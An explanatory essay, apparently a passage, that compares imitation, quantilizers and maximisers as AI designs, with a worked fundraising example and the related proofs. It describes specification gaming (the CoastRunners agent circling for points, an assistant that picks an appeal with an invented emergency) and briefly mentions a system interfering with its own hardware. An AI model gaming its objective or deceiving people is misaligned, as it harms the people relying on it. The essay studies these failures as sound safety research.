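# Imitation versus optimisation: when selecting among human-like actions is worth its worst-case cost

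## Copying people and adding a stated objective

An AI system can act on somebody's behalf by imitation or by optimisation. An imitating system does what a person would have done, so it does no better than that person. An optimising system takes whichever available action gets the highest score on a measure its designers chose, and it can do great damage when that measure leaves out something important.

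Some methods combine copying people with pursuing a stated objective. A quantilizer, for example, picks at random among the human-like actions that score best. Whether such a mixture beats plain copying depends on how much the selection adds to the score and how much protection it gives up. The question has some practical importance because Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, described the leading language models of the time as a mixture of this general sort, in which a model is first trained only to predict, then trained for reward with a penalty for straying far from the original predictive model.

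### One choice among many plans

Suppose a small charity needs a plan for its fundraising appeal each year, and until now an experienced fundraiser has picked it. This year the charity's assistant will pick once, and the charity will carry out whichever plan the assistant picks.

The fundraiser's choice of plan would vary, depending largely on which ideas came to her that day. Suppose that out of every 100 times she faced this situation, she would write to past donors 50 times, organise a sponsored walk 30 times, hold a dinner 19 times and, on one bad day, send out an appeal that invents an emergency. These frequencies give the human policy, D, which is the probability distribution over the actions a person would take in the situation.

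The charity has told the assistant to raise money. The stated utility, U, is the objective that the designers wrote down or trained. Here it is the amount a plan raises this year, in thousands of pounds. Hidden value, I, is whatever else matters about an action, such as its effect on whether donors will still trust the charity next year. It may be negative, as with a lie to donors, or positive, as with a walk that also brings in new volunteers. The true value of an action is V = U + I. The assistant knows D and U but not I.

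| Plan | Human policy D | Stated utility U | Hidden value I | True value V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to past donors | 50% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Sponsored walk | 30% | 24 | +2 | 26 |
| Dinner | 19% | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Appeal with an invented emergency | 1% | 60 | −200 | −140 |

The figures are invented, but the way of dividing up the problem comes from Carey (2019). *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* splits performance into an "explicit reward" U and an unknown "implicit reward" I, and calls the actions, U, the possible functions I, and D together a "robust reward problem". Writing V as a sum assumes nothing by itself, because any true value equals U plus some remainder. The only substantive assumptions are those made about the remainder.

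### What copying the fundraiser achieves

Imitation means drawing the action from D with no selection. An assistant that does this raises 23.5 on average. Its average hidden value is −1.4, because the 1% chance of the invented emergency subtracts 2 and the walk's new volunteers add 0.6. Its average true value is therefore 22.1. The fundraiser's averages are the same, because the fundraiser and the assistant both choose from D.

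This is the attraction of imitation, and it holds even if nobody knows what the hidden value is. The assistant causes harms that the charity forgot to write down, or never thought of, at the same rate as the fundraiser would, and the charity has lived with that rate for years. The fundraiser may never have written "do not lie to donors" in an instruction, but 99 times out of 100 she doesn't lie to them, and an assistant that copies her lies just as rarely.

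The limit has the same source. An exact copy may be faster and cheaper than the fundraiser, and it may serve a thousand charities at once, but each single choice is on average as good as hers and no better. Some of what it leaves on the table is not even exotic. The dinner raises 30, well above her average, and is as honest as the letter, but she would pick it less than one time in five. An assistant that only copies her will do likewise. (Exact copying is also an idealisation. A real system learns from a limited record of what people did, and it ends up with an approximation to D.)

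### What maximising the stated utility achieves

A system that maximises U is free of the fundraiser's habits and can find actions that no person would have tried. Sometimes this has no downside. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, whose 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol surprised human experts and proved pivotal. AlphaGo's objective was to win the game, and its designers wanted nothing else from it, so whatever improved its score also gave them a better result.

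In the charity's case the objective, U, is incomplete. The plan with the highest U is the invented emergency, which raises 60 but has a true value of −140. The fundraiser would choose it one time in a hundred, whereas the maximiser always does. This maximiser considers only plans that a fundraiser might pick. One that searched all possible plans could be riskier still, because it could choose something she would never do.

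Researchers call this specification gaming, which means behaviour that satisfies an objective as written but misses its purpose. Carey opens his paper with several cases, the best known of which comes from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports it at first hand. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Their agent, a program that learned by trial and error to raise its score, found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

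The boat race is a small example of the trade-off. The score is U, finishing the race is most of what U leaves out, and the human players supply D. The agent beat the human players on U but failed at the task as measured by V. A system that copied people would have had a lower score than the agent, but OpenAI names learning from demonstrations as one remedy because the vast majority of people would try to complete the course and the system would do the same.

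In another of Carey's cases, simulated creatures evolved under selection for speed of movement. The designers hoped they would walk, but the creatures grew large legs and fell over, which moved them quickly but only once.

These are games and simulations in which nothing of value broke. They show that the mechanism exists, but not how often it will matter elsewhere. Carey grants that designers sometimes welcome this kind of creativity and use it to repair the objective afterwards. Repair requires a second attempt, though, and the charity that has lied to its donors doesn't get one. Neither does a trading system that makes money but crashes the stock market in the process, an example from the abstract of the paper that introduced quantilizers.

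Krakovna and colleagues make two observations that suggest writing objectives more carefully is not enough. First, a slight error in the objective may do no harm with a weak algorithm, which never finds the strange solution, but serious harm with a strong one, which does. Getting U right therefore matters more as systems improve. Second, welcome and unwelcome surprises lie on one spectrum, with no objective way to tell them apart. They compare AlphaGo's move with the behaviour of a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The arm was rewarded according to the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over. Both solutions were unexpected and scored well. A safeguard that depends on somebody recognising the bad surprises in advance is therefore weak. A safeguard built on D needs no such recognition, which is a good part of its appeal.

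### What counts as a guarantee

The assistant should have a high expected U, because U was chosen deliberately and usually measures something worth having. There should also be some assurance about how badly things can go if U is wrong.

A policy is any rule, random or not, for choosing an action. In this debate, a policy's "guarantee" is the lowest expected true value it can have over all the hidden-value functions that the assumptions allow. If the assumptions allow every function, any plan could have a hidden value of minus a billion, so no policy can assure good performance, as Carey notes.

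Something has to limit I, and Carey's limit runs through the person. Assume that the human policy's average hidden value is no worse than −k, or in symbols

E[I(a)] ≥ −k, where the action a comes from D.

Here k is the hidden-loss budget, and Carey calls demonstrations that meet the condition "k-adequate". He reasons that a good teacher may leave some things out of the objective or the instructions, but must then show them in her actions. In the table, the fundraiser's average hidden value is −1.4, so her demonstrations meet the condition for any k of 1.4 or more. If she routinely misled donors, k would have to be large, and copying her would offer little reassurance.

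The budget restricts an average and leaves single actions alone. An action that the person hardly ever takes can be catastrophic without breaking it.

An example with two plans shows how the guarantee works. Suppose the fundraiser would send the letter (U = 20) nine times out of ten and hold the dinner (U = 30) one time out of ten. Let k = 2, and assume that no plan has positive hidden value. The hidden values are unknown, and could be zero for both plans. They could also be zero for the letter and −20 for the dinner, since a loss of 20 with probability one in ten averages 2, which uses up the budget.

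An assistant that always holds the dinner has an expected U of 30. Of the functions the budget allows, the worst for this assistant has −20 on the dinner, so the assistant's guarantee is 30 − 20 = 10.

An assistant that imitates has an expected U of 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 30 = 21. If the whole loss falls on the dinner, nine draws in ten have a true value of 20 and the tenth has a true value of 10, for an average of 19. If the whole loss falls on the letter, the letter's hidden value is about −2.2, and the average is again 19. The imitator's expected true value is at least 19 for any split of the loss within the budget. Compared with always holding the dinner, imitation lowers expected U by 9 and raises the guarantee by 9.

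It is easy to misread that 19 as the worst thing that can happen. It isn't. On the day, the imitating assistant may well draw the dinner, and if the dinner is the plan with the hidden loss, the charity ends up with 10. The guarantee is an expectation over the assistant's random draw, taken under the least favourable hidden-value function. Carey's formula has the same order built into it. The designer looks for the policy S that achieves

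max over S of ( min over I of E[U(a) + I(a)] ), where a comes from S,

and the minimum runs over all functions I that respect the budget. The least favourable function may depend on the policy, but it cannot depend on which action the policy then happens to draw.

The guarantee covers the case where hidden values are arranged in the least favourable way, but nothing in the set-up implies that they are. If the dinner has no hidden cost, the assistant that always holds it earns 30. The more a charity suspects that its stated objective leaves something out, the more weight it will put on the guarantee.

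Carey proves that the result for imitation holds in general. For every hidden-value function that respects the budget, the expected true value of imitation is at least the human policy's average U minus k. The proof takes one line because the budget is an average over D and imitation draws from D. It does not assume that hidden value is never positive, which the two-plan example used only for the assistant that always holds the dinner. Any other policy changes the probabilities of actions, so the budget no longer applies to it directly.

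### Who made the argument

Jessica Taylor developed the quantilizer in 2015 as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that studies the safety of advanced AI. She described it in a paper for a workshop on AI, ethics and society at the 2016 AAAI conference, and MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, reproduces the abstract. Taylor writes γ for what is here D, and her example of γ is a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them. She hoped the system would be more useful than a "digitized human", because the utility function directs it towards good outcomes in novel ways, and safer than a maximiser, because γ keeps it near what people do. According to Carey, the quantilizer was the first formal proposal for dealing with specification gaming.

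Much of the discussion took place on web forums. *Quantilization*, an index page on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, dates Taylor's first post on the subject to 28 September 2015 and a second, on avoiding Goodhart's law, to 9 January 2016. Goodhart's law is roughly that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. The page describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

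Ryan Carey, at Oxford, asked when quantilizers are the right tool in a post of 5 February 2019 and in his paper of the same year. He compared them with pure imitation and pure optimisation under several assumptions about hidden value, including the possibility that it is positive, so that departing from the human policy can forgo benefits as well as cause harm. Rohin Shah, who then edited a newsletter on alignment research, summarised Taylor's paper and Carey's post together in 2019. As he summarised it, the argument is that imitation will typically be better for someone who wants both a high U and a good worst-case bound, because any added optimisation can weaken the bound drastically and usually does not raise U by as much.

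## Quantilizers and their worst-case bound

A quantilizer takes the part of the human policy D that scores best on the stated utility U and draws an action at random from that part. A number q, greater than 0 and at most 1, sets the size of the part. With q = 0.1, the system chooses from the best tenth of what the person might have done, measured by probability rather than by number of actions. An action that the person takes half the time therefore makes up far more of D than one she takes once in a thousand.

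### The definition, with ties

We can find how likely a q-quantilizer is to take an action a by ranking all the actions by U. Let G(a) be the total human probability of the actions that score strictly higher than a, and let T(a) be the total human probability of a and any actions that tie with it. There are three cases.

- If G(a) + T(a) ≤ q, the tied group fits inside the top fraction, and a has probability D(a)/q.
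- If G(a) ≥ q, better actions already fill the top fraction, and a has probability 0.
- Otherwise the group straddles the threshold. The room left is q − G(a), and the tied actions share it in proportion to D, so a has probability (D(a)/T(a)) × (q − G(a))/q.

Dividing by q makes the probabilities add up to one.

Shah's summary gives a small example. A person would choose A with probability 1/4, B with probability 1/2 and C with probability 1/4, and U ranks them in that order from best to worst. The 1/4-quantilizer always chooses A, because A alone fills the top quarter. For the 1/2-quantilizer, the top half consists of 1/4 from A and 1/4 from B, so each is equally likely. For the 3/8-quantilizer, A contributes 2/8 and B contributes 1/8, so A is twice as likely as B.

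| q | A | B | C | Largest increase over D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 time |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 2 times |
| 3/8 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2⅔ times |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 times |

Lowering q below 1/4 changes nothing, because A already has all the probability. In general, the quantilizer takes only actions that the person might take, and as q approaches 0 it settles on the best-scoring of these.

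Now suppose that B and C tie on U. The 1/2-quantilizer still gives A probability 1/2 and splits the rest two to one between B and C, so B gets 1/3 and C gets 1/6. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses this proportional rule, while Carey allows any order among tied actions, so B could get the whole remainder. The choice doesn't affect expected U, since tied actions have the same U, and the bound below holds either way.

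### Why the expected hidden loss is at most k/q

The last column of the table never exceeds 1/q, and this is true of every quantilizer. An action above the threshold has probability exactly D(a)/q, and an action below it has probability 0. At the threshold, the room left over is smaller than the tied group needs, so q − G(a) is less than T(a), and the probability comes out below D(a)/q. In every case

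Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q,

where Q(a) is the probability under the quantilizer.

The bound on hidden loss follows in two steps. Assume that hidden value is never positive, and write the hidden loss of an action as L(a) = −I(a), which is then zero or more. Multiply both sides of the inequality by L(a) and add up over all actions:

sum of Q(a)L(a) ≤ (1/q) × sum of D(a)L(a).

On the left is the quantilizer's expected hidden loss. The sum on the right is the person's expected hidden loss, which the hidden-loss budget limits to k. The quantilizer's expected hidden loss is therefore at most k/q, and its expected true value is at least its expected U minus k/q. (The multiplication needs losses that are never negative, so an action with positive hidden value breaks this version of the proof.)

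According to MIRI's account of Taylor's result, the expected cost of relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of relying on the base distribution, and the expected cost of relying on a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times as high.

The charity's fundraising plans show that these limits can be exact. If we ignore the sponsored walk's hidden benefit of 2, no plan has positive hidden value and the fundraiser's expected hidden loss is 2, so k can be 2. The best tenth of her policy consists of the invented emergency (1%) and 9 of the dinner's 19 percentage points. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore invents an emergency one time in ten and holds the dinner otherwise. Its expected U is 33, against the fundraiser's 23.5, and its expected hidden loss is 20, ten times hers. A 0.01-quantilizer always invents the emergency, so its expected U is 60 and its expected hidden loss is 200, a hundred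 times hers.

The proof works for any U, so the loss stays within k/q even if U was designed to pick out the most harmful plans. If the person has a one-in-a-million chance of doing something disastrous, a 0.01-quantilizer has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance of doing it, whatever the disaster is.

MIRI's announcement uses this property to answer an old objection to "satisficing", the policy of accepting any action that is good enough. The objection is that building a maximiser to do the job may well be good enough, so a satisficer could do that and stop being moderate. If people hardly ever hand a job to a maximiser, a quantilizer hardly ever does either. Likewise, a quantilizer with the goal of curing cancer would hardly ever reduce cancer rates by spreading another fatal illness, provided people hardly ever do so. How rare these actions are also depends on q, though. If people take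 an action one time in a thousand, a 0.01-quantilizer may take it as often as one time in ten.

### Why quantilizing is the best use of the limit

Taylor also proved a converse. Suppose a designer wants a policy P whose expected hidden loss is at most 1/q times the person's, however losses are assigned to actions. The converse establishes which policies meet this requirement and which of them has the highest expected U.

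If P takes some action a* with probability greater than D(a*)/q, it breaks the requirement when a* has a hidden loss of 1/D(a*) and every other action has none. The person's expected loss is then D(a*) × 1/D(a*) = 1, while the expected loss under P is P(a*)/D(a*), which is more than 1/q. In Shah's example with q = 1/2, a policy that chose A 60% of the time would break the requirement. If A has a loss of 4 and the other actions have none, the person loses 1 on average and the policy loses 2.4, more than twice as much.

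A qualifying policy must therefore satisfy P(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a. An action that the person would never take must have probability zero, because a loss on it can be arbitrarily large without adding to the person's expected loss. The earlier two-step proof shows that any policy within these limits qualifies, so the limits are equivalent to the requirement on losses.

A policy can give each action a probability of at most D(a)/q, and the probabilities must sum to 1. The q-quantilizer maximises expected U under these constraints. It gives the highest-scoring action as much probability as the limit allows, then the next highest, and so on until the total reaches 1. If a policy gave probability to a lower-scoring action while a higher-scoring one was still below its limit, moving some of that probability to the higher-scoring action would raise expected U.

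Carey's forum post *When to use quantilization* compares quantilizers with other policies that stay within the actions a person might take. Let t be the largest factor by which such a policy increases the probability of any action. In the worst case, the whole hidden loss lies on the action with that increase, and the policy's expected loss is tk. The quantilizer with q = 1/t has the same worst-case loss and at least as much expected U. Varying q therefore gives the best available combinations of expected U and worst-case loss, an observation Carey credits to Vanessa Kosoy. The theorem does not determine the best value of q, which may be 1, the value at which a quantilizer is pure imitation.

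Many people ask why a quantilizer keeps the very top of the ranking, where the strangest actions tend to be. In the charity's case, dropping the top 1% would remove only the invented emergency. An assistant that always held the dinner would have an expected U of 30. It would make the dinner 1/0.19, or about 5.3, times as likely as under D, so its worst-case hidden loss would be 10.5. A 0.19-quantilizer has the same worst-case loss and an expected U of 31.6, because it keeps a 5% chance of the emergency. The quantilizer is therefore better by the guarantee, but much worse by the true values in the table, at about 21 against 30 for always holding the dinner.

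This is because the budget contains no information about where the harm lies. Under the theorem's assumptions, the dinner is as likely to be the harmful plan as the emergency is. In the LessWrong discussion *Why don’t quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, someone replied that cutting off the top can be optimal if U becomes a worse guide to true value quickly enough as one moves away from the cases where it is reliable. That seems right, and it fits specification gaming rather well, since the boat that circled for points had a suspiciously high score. But the designer then has to know something about how U fails. A commenter on another forum post, *Explained simply quantilizers*, suggested drawing from between the 85th and 95th percentiles, and the answer was that this band would usually contain bad actions too.

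### Why a rule that picks one action has no such bound

A maximiser gives one action a probability of 1. If the person would take that action with probability D(a), the maximiser makes it 1/D(a) times as likely, and its hidden loss can be as large as k/D(a). With four plans, this may be tolerable. But an action is often something like the full text of a letter, and a person is very unlikely to write any particular letter word for word, so k/D(a) can be very large.

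The bound doesn't hold if the system instead chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of U and the logarithm of D(a), even though this gives it credit for being human-like and excludes actions that a person would never take.

Suppose the fundraiser is equally likely to write any of a million different letters. All of them are then equally human-like, so the second term is the same for every letter and the rule picks the one with the highest U, just as a maximiser would. That letter's probability rises from one in a million to one, so with k = 2 the worst-case hidden loss is two million. A 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the best hundred thousand letters. Each becomes ten times as likely, so the worst-case expected loss is still 20. If there were a billion possible letters, the loss under the weighted sum could be a thousand times larger, but the quantilizer's bound would still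 be 20.

The problem is settling on one fixed action, however reasonable the score that selected it. *When to use quantilization* makes the same point about schemes that alternate between imitation and optimisation, because they too can end up on a single action. Carey adds in the paper that, as far as he knew, the published algorithms for combining imitation with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a reward) were all variations on a weighted sum. Their designers used demonstrations for purposes other than dealing with errors in the reward, so the criticism applies only to people who would adopt such a method as a safeguard against them.

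### Best-of-N as an approximation

Running an exact quantilizer requires finding the threshold. One can estimate the threshold by drawing many actions from D and scoring them, then draw new actions until one scores above it. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* describes this procedure and a simpler one that is "almost as good", which is to draw N actions and take the best (best-of-N).

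Best-of-N can return an action a only if a appears among the N draws. Each draw produces a with probability D(a), so the chance that a appears at all is at most N × D(a). No action therefore becomes more than N times as likely as under D, and when hidden value is never positive, the expected hidden loss is at most Nk. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves the same limit for language models, with the model's original policy in place of D.

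Best-of-N thus has the same worst-case limit as a quantilizer with q = 1/N, and by Taylor's theorem it cannot have a higher expected U. It falls short because it sometimes chooses actions outside the top 1/N. *BOND* (2024), a paper on training a language model to reproduce best-of-N's choices directly, derives the exact probability of each output. If each action is rare and there are no ties, this probability is roughly D(a) × N × p^(N−1), where p is the share of the human policy that scores no higher than a. With N = 10, the very best actions become ten times as likely, those at the 90th percentile about 3.9 times as likely, and those at the median about one fiftieth as likely. A 0.1-quantilizer makes every action above the 90th percentile ten times as likely and never chooses one below it. Best-of-10 chooses from the top tenth only about 65% of the time.

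"Almost as good" is a fair description in the charity's case. Best-of-10 has an expected U of 32.2, compared with 33 for the 0.1-quantilizer, and an expected hidden loss of 19.1, compared with 20.

The procedure needs no estimate of D(a) for any action, only the ability to sample. The amount of sampling rises with N, however, so a selection as strong as one in a million takes a million draws. The limit also rises with N. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a paper on how systems exploit flaws in their scoring, observes that best-of-N can only return what the original policy might have produced, and that its chance of finding an exploit depends on the exploit's rarity and the number of draws. An exploit with a probability of one in a million turns up in at most one run in ten thousand when N is 100, but in almost every run when N is ten million.

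The same paper cites a bound on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of best-of-N from the original policy. This divergence is the logarithm of the factor by which each action has become more or less likely, averaged over the actions the new policy takes. For best-of-N it is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.4 when N = 10. Developers commonly penalise this divergence when they train language models for reward, but keeping it small is a weaker condition than a quantilizer's limit. Suppose a policy imitates 99% of the time and otherwise takes one particular action that a person would take once in a billion times. Its KL divergence is only about 0.15, yet it has made that action ten million times as likely, and its worst-case hidden loss is about ten million times k. Taylor's limit can protect against a loss concentrated on one action because it applies to each action separately, not to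 an average.

### Does a quantilizer only limit the number of bits?

In November 2021, itaibn0 raised a more basic objection in the LessWrong post *Quantilizer ≡ Optimizer with a Bounded Amount of Output*, claiming that a q-quantilizer is for practical purposes a perfect optimiser that may output only about log₂(1/q) bits. A bit is one choice between two options, so q = 0.1 corresponds to about 3.3 bits and q = 0.01 to about 6.6. itaibn0 considered quantilizers a failure because MIRI researchers had already considered controlling a powerful AI by restricting its output, and had generally not been satisfied with the idea.

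A quantilizer matches the performance of an optimiser restricted to strategies of about log₂(1/q) bits, up to a fixed number of extra bits. In a long list of strategies drawn at random, about one in every 1/q belongs to the top fraction q, so an optimiser can find a good one early in the list and identify it by its position, which takes about log₂(1/q) bits. Conversely, suppose a strategy can be written in n bits. If strategies are random strings of bits in a suitable code, about one in 2ⁿ will begin with that strategy and carry it out, so a quantilizer with q near 1/2ⁿ must do about as well as the best strategy of that length.

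This is a useful way to measure how hard a quantilizer is optimising. A q of one in a billion, for example, amounts to about 30 bits of optimisation, which is a great deal. The argument also shows why the base distribution matters so much. Its second half assumes that strategies are random strings, and a random string can encode a short, effective and dangerous program about as easily as a harmless one of the same length. The factor of 1/q still holds for that distribution, but at q = 0.01 it only guarantees that the quantilizer is at most a hundred times as harmful as a random program, which is not very reassuring if random programs might do anything.

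The objection does not apply to a quantilizer built on the human policy, because the effect of a few bits of choice depends on the options available. Suppose a superintelligent optimiser can only pick one of ten plans, each freshly drawn from what the fundraiser would do. It has 3.3 bits of choice and is doing best-of-10, so the expected hidden loss is at most 10k, regardless of its intelligence or goals. If it could write the ten plans itself, it would still output 3.3 bits, but the expected hidden loss would have no bound.

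The equal scores on U that itaibn0's argument establishes therefore do not imply equal hidden losses. For a quantilizer based on D, counting bits of selection restates Taylor's bound on a logarithmic scale, where each further bit doubles the limit on expected hidden loss. However, the bound covers only the action the system finally takes. If a very capable system could affect the world while still ranking plans, for instance by interfering with the computer it runs on, neither the bits nor the factor of 1/q would account for the damage.

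## The argument for imitation when both goals count

Once a designer has settled on a human policy D, a quantilizer leaves only q to choose. The case that Shah summarised for usually choosing q = 1, or imitation, runs as follows:

1. The designer wants the highest guarantee.
2. Hidden value is never positive, and it averages at least −k under D.
3. Selecting the top fraction q raises expected U by some amount, the gain.
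4. The same selection multiplies the possible hidden loss by 1/q, from k to k/q.
5. As q falls, the gain usually grows more slowly than the possible loss.
6. Imitation therefore usually has the higher guarantee.

The last step doesn't quite follow. If the gain grows more slowly than the loss, the loss must eventually be larger, but the gain can be larger for a while first. Whether imitation is better at a particular q depends on the sizes of the two.

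### The break-even condition

Imitation has a guarantee equal to the person's average U minus k. A q-quantilizer has a guarantee equal to its own, higher, average U minus k/q. Both figures are exact, because Carey proves that some hidden-value function within the budget brings performance all the way down to them. Subtracting one from the other shows that quantilizing beats imitation only if

gain > k × (1/q − 1).

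The right-hand side is the penalty for selecting. At q = 0.5 it equals k, and at q = 0.1 it equals 9k. (If q is smaller than the human probability of the top-scoring action, no action becomes a full 1/q times as likely, and the penalty is smaller than the formula gives.)

The charity's fundraising plans show the condition going both ways. As before, ignore the sponsored walk's hidden benefit, so that k = 2.

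| Policy | Expected U | Possible hidden loss | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 23.5 | 2 | 21.5 |
| 0.5-quantilizer | 27 | 4 | 23 |
| 0.2-quantilizer | 31.5 | 10 | 21.5 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 33 | 20 | 13 |

Selecting the top half gains 3.5 for a penalty of 2, so it beats imitation. Selecting the top fifth gains 8 for a penalty of 8, so it breaks even. Selecting the top tenth gains 9.5 for a penalty of 18, so it does worse than imitation.

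Rearranging the condition shows why this happens. The person's average U is a weighted average of the mean U of the actions the quantilizer keeps and the mean U of those it discards, so selection is worthwhile only if the discarded actions score, on average, more than k below the person's overall average. The 0.5-quantilizer discards only letters, which raise 20, or 3.5 below the average of 23.5. The 0.1-quantilizer also discards the walk and about half of the dinners. Its discarded plans average 22.4, only 1.1 below the fundraiser's average, which is too little to make selection worthwhile at a budget of 2.

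### How quickly the gain grows

The gain in U from selection depends on how the person's scores are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, the gain is the height of the curve at the cut-off divided by q. Both the gain and k are in standard deviations of U.

| q | Gain in expected U | Penalty | Selection pays if k is below |
|---|---|---|---|
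| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1k | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 9k | 0.195 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 99k | 0.027 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 999k | 0.0034 |

Going from the top tenth of actions to the top hundredth adds about 0.9 standard deviations to expected U and 90k to the penalty, where k is the person's average hidden loss. At q = 0.001, selection is better than imitation only if k is less than about 1/300 of a standard deviation of U, and few designers could claim to know that it is.

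The conclusion needs the word "usually" because, on the bell curve, very light selection can beat imitation. A quantilizer that drops only the worst hundredth of actions (q = 0.99) does so for any k below 2.67, since the actions it drops are so poor. A normal distribution has no lowest score, so some sufficiently light selection beats imitation however large k is. But selection this light raises expected U very little, by less than 0.03 at q = 0.99. The table therefore supports a claim only about selection strong enough to make a real difference to U.

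Selection gains more when the distribution of values has a long upper tail. In a Pareto distribution, which economists use for wealth, a few enormous values supply much of the average. With an exponent of 1.5 and a mean of 3, the gain is about 11 at q = 0.1 and about 297 at q = 0.001, so selection is worthwhile for k below 1.2 and 0.30 respectively. The gain still grows more slowly than the penalty, but the difference is much smaller than with shorter tails, and a designer with a modest k might reasonably select quite hard.

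### Two limiting cases, and full maximisation

Carey's forum post covers two extreme cases. If U is flat, so that every action scores the same, selection gains nothing and imitation is best for any k above zero. If k is zero, none of the actions the person might take carries a hidden loss, because losses that are never negative can average zero only if each of them is zero. The designer can then safely take the best-scoring of those actions.

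For any k above zero, Carey all but excludes full maximisation. The reason is easiest to see if we write the quantilizer's guarantee as

(contribution of the top fraction to the person's average U − k) / q.

When the average U is finite, the contribution of the top fraction q shrinks towards zero as q does. Once that contribution drops below k, the numerator is negative, and dividing by an ever smaller q sends the guarantee towards minus infinity. Only an infinite average U could prevent this, and Carey calls that situation pathological.

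This reasoning assumes that the best actions are vanishingly rare under D. When there are only a few plans, which method has the better guarantee depends on k. In the earlier example with only a letter and a dinner, always holding the dinner guaranteed 10 and imitation guaranteed 19 when k was 2. With k = 0.5, the dinner guarantees 30 − 5 = 25 and imitation guarantees 20.5, so maximisation has the better guarantee.

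### In what sense imitation "dominates"

One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Imitation does not dominate quantilizing. Selection never lowers expected U, since the best part of a distribution cannot average less than the whole. In the charity's case, each step down the table raises both expected U and the possible hidden loss. Every q is an efficient trade-off between the two, and Taylor's theorem gives no reason to prefer one q to another.

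For a designer who cares about both U and the bound on hidden loss, the argument for imitation depends on adding the two together. The claim is that selection raises U by less than it worsens the bound, so the sum falls. A designer who cared only about U would select as hard as possible, and one who cared only about the bound would imitate regardless of U.

Adding them at equal weight is not an arbitrary choice of units, because true value is U + I by definition, so a hidden loss of 1 cancels one unit of U. The degree of pessimism is a real choice. If a designer thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the hidden losses fall in the worst possible way, and that otherwise they are unrelated to U, the expected penalty is a tenth of the figure in the table. With normally distributed scores and k = 1, selecting the top tenth is then worthwhile (a gain of 1.75 against a penalty of 0.9), but selecting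 the top hundredth still is not (2.67 against 9.9). So even a fairly optimistic designer should refuse strong selection.

### Whether the worst case is the right standard

Planning for the worst case may seem paranoid, since nobody is arranging hidden losses to thwart the charity. If hidden loss had no connection with U, the top tenth of plans would have the same average hidden loss as the rest, so selection would add none. In general, suppose the selected actions have r times the person's average hidden loss. Selection is then worthwhile if the gain exceeds k(r − 1). For the top tenth of a normal distribution with k = 1, r must be below about 2.75, whereas in the worst case it is 10.

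Specification gaming is a reason to expect a high r. A flaw in the objective gives some harmful actions an undeserved high score, so ranking by U puts them at the top even if nobody intends harm. The invented emergency is an example, which is why the charity's 0.1-quantilizer suffers the full worst case. But many objectives have more ordinary flaws. If the charity had only forgotten to count postage, the loss would fall mainly on letters, and selecting for U would reduce it.

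Shah points out that quantilizing is optimal for its own set-up, so doing better requires a further assumption or another source of information. One could assume that U is at least somewhat reasonable, or let a person inspect and correct the plan before it is carried out. Either would lower the penalty, though inspection helps only with harms the inspector can recognise.

Tom Everitt and colleagues limit the errors differently in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). They assume that observed rewards are correct except in a limited number of "corrupt" states, and their quantilising agent chooses at random among states whose observed reward is above a threshold. Suppose 100 states have observed rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one of them is corrupt and has a true reward of 0. The paper's formula sets the threshold at 1 minus the square root of the share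 of corrupt states, which is 0.9. About ten states pass, at least nine of them are not corrupt, and the average true reward is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Choosing at random among all 100 states gives about 0.5 on average, and choosing the state with the highest observed reward may give 0.

That result is consistent with the argument for imitation, because the break-even condition also favours selection here. With one corrupt state in a hundred and a loss of at most 1 in that state, k is at most 0.01. Selecting the top tenth then gains 0.45, against a penalty of at most 0.09. Selection does well because the assumption makes hidden loss small compared with the spread in U.

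### Whether anyone can know k

The whole comparison therefore depends on k, which is hard to measure because much of it may come from events too rare to appear in any record. The fundraiser's invented emergency has a probability of 1% and accounts for the entire budget of 2. Over 100 independent choices, there is a 37% chance that she would never invent one, and the charity would then conclude that her hidden loss was zero. An action with a probability of one in a million and a loss of two million would contribute just as much to k, and no realistic record would reveal it.

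This uncertainty favours imitation. If the true k is 1 higher than the designer believed, imitation's guarantee falls by 1 and the 0.1-quantilizer's falls by 10. A designer needs an estimate of k to choose a sensible q, but can imitate without one if the person's ordinary performance is acceptable. Jeremy Gillen's post *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) treats the right strength of optimisation as dependent on knowledge of the error in the objective. In its toy examples, the best policy moves further from the starting distribution as that knowledge improves.

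Shah is more hopeful about strong selection. He suggests that a quantilizer with q at one in a million could be acceptable, because any unintended consequence it deliberately chose would have to be one that a person had a one-in-a-million chance of causing, which plausibly rules out really bad outcomes. For normally distributed scores, such a quantilizer gains about 4.9 and incurs a penalty of nearly a million times k, so the two views are compatible only if k is below about five millionths. Shah assumes that people almost never cause disasters in the task at hand, which may be right for writing a fundraising letter but wrong for running a laboratory.

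When k is large, imitation may be a poor choice too. In Taylor's version of the problem, the system can decline to act, and does so when even the best quantilizer cannot guarantee a positive result.

### More powerful, so more dangerous

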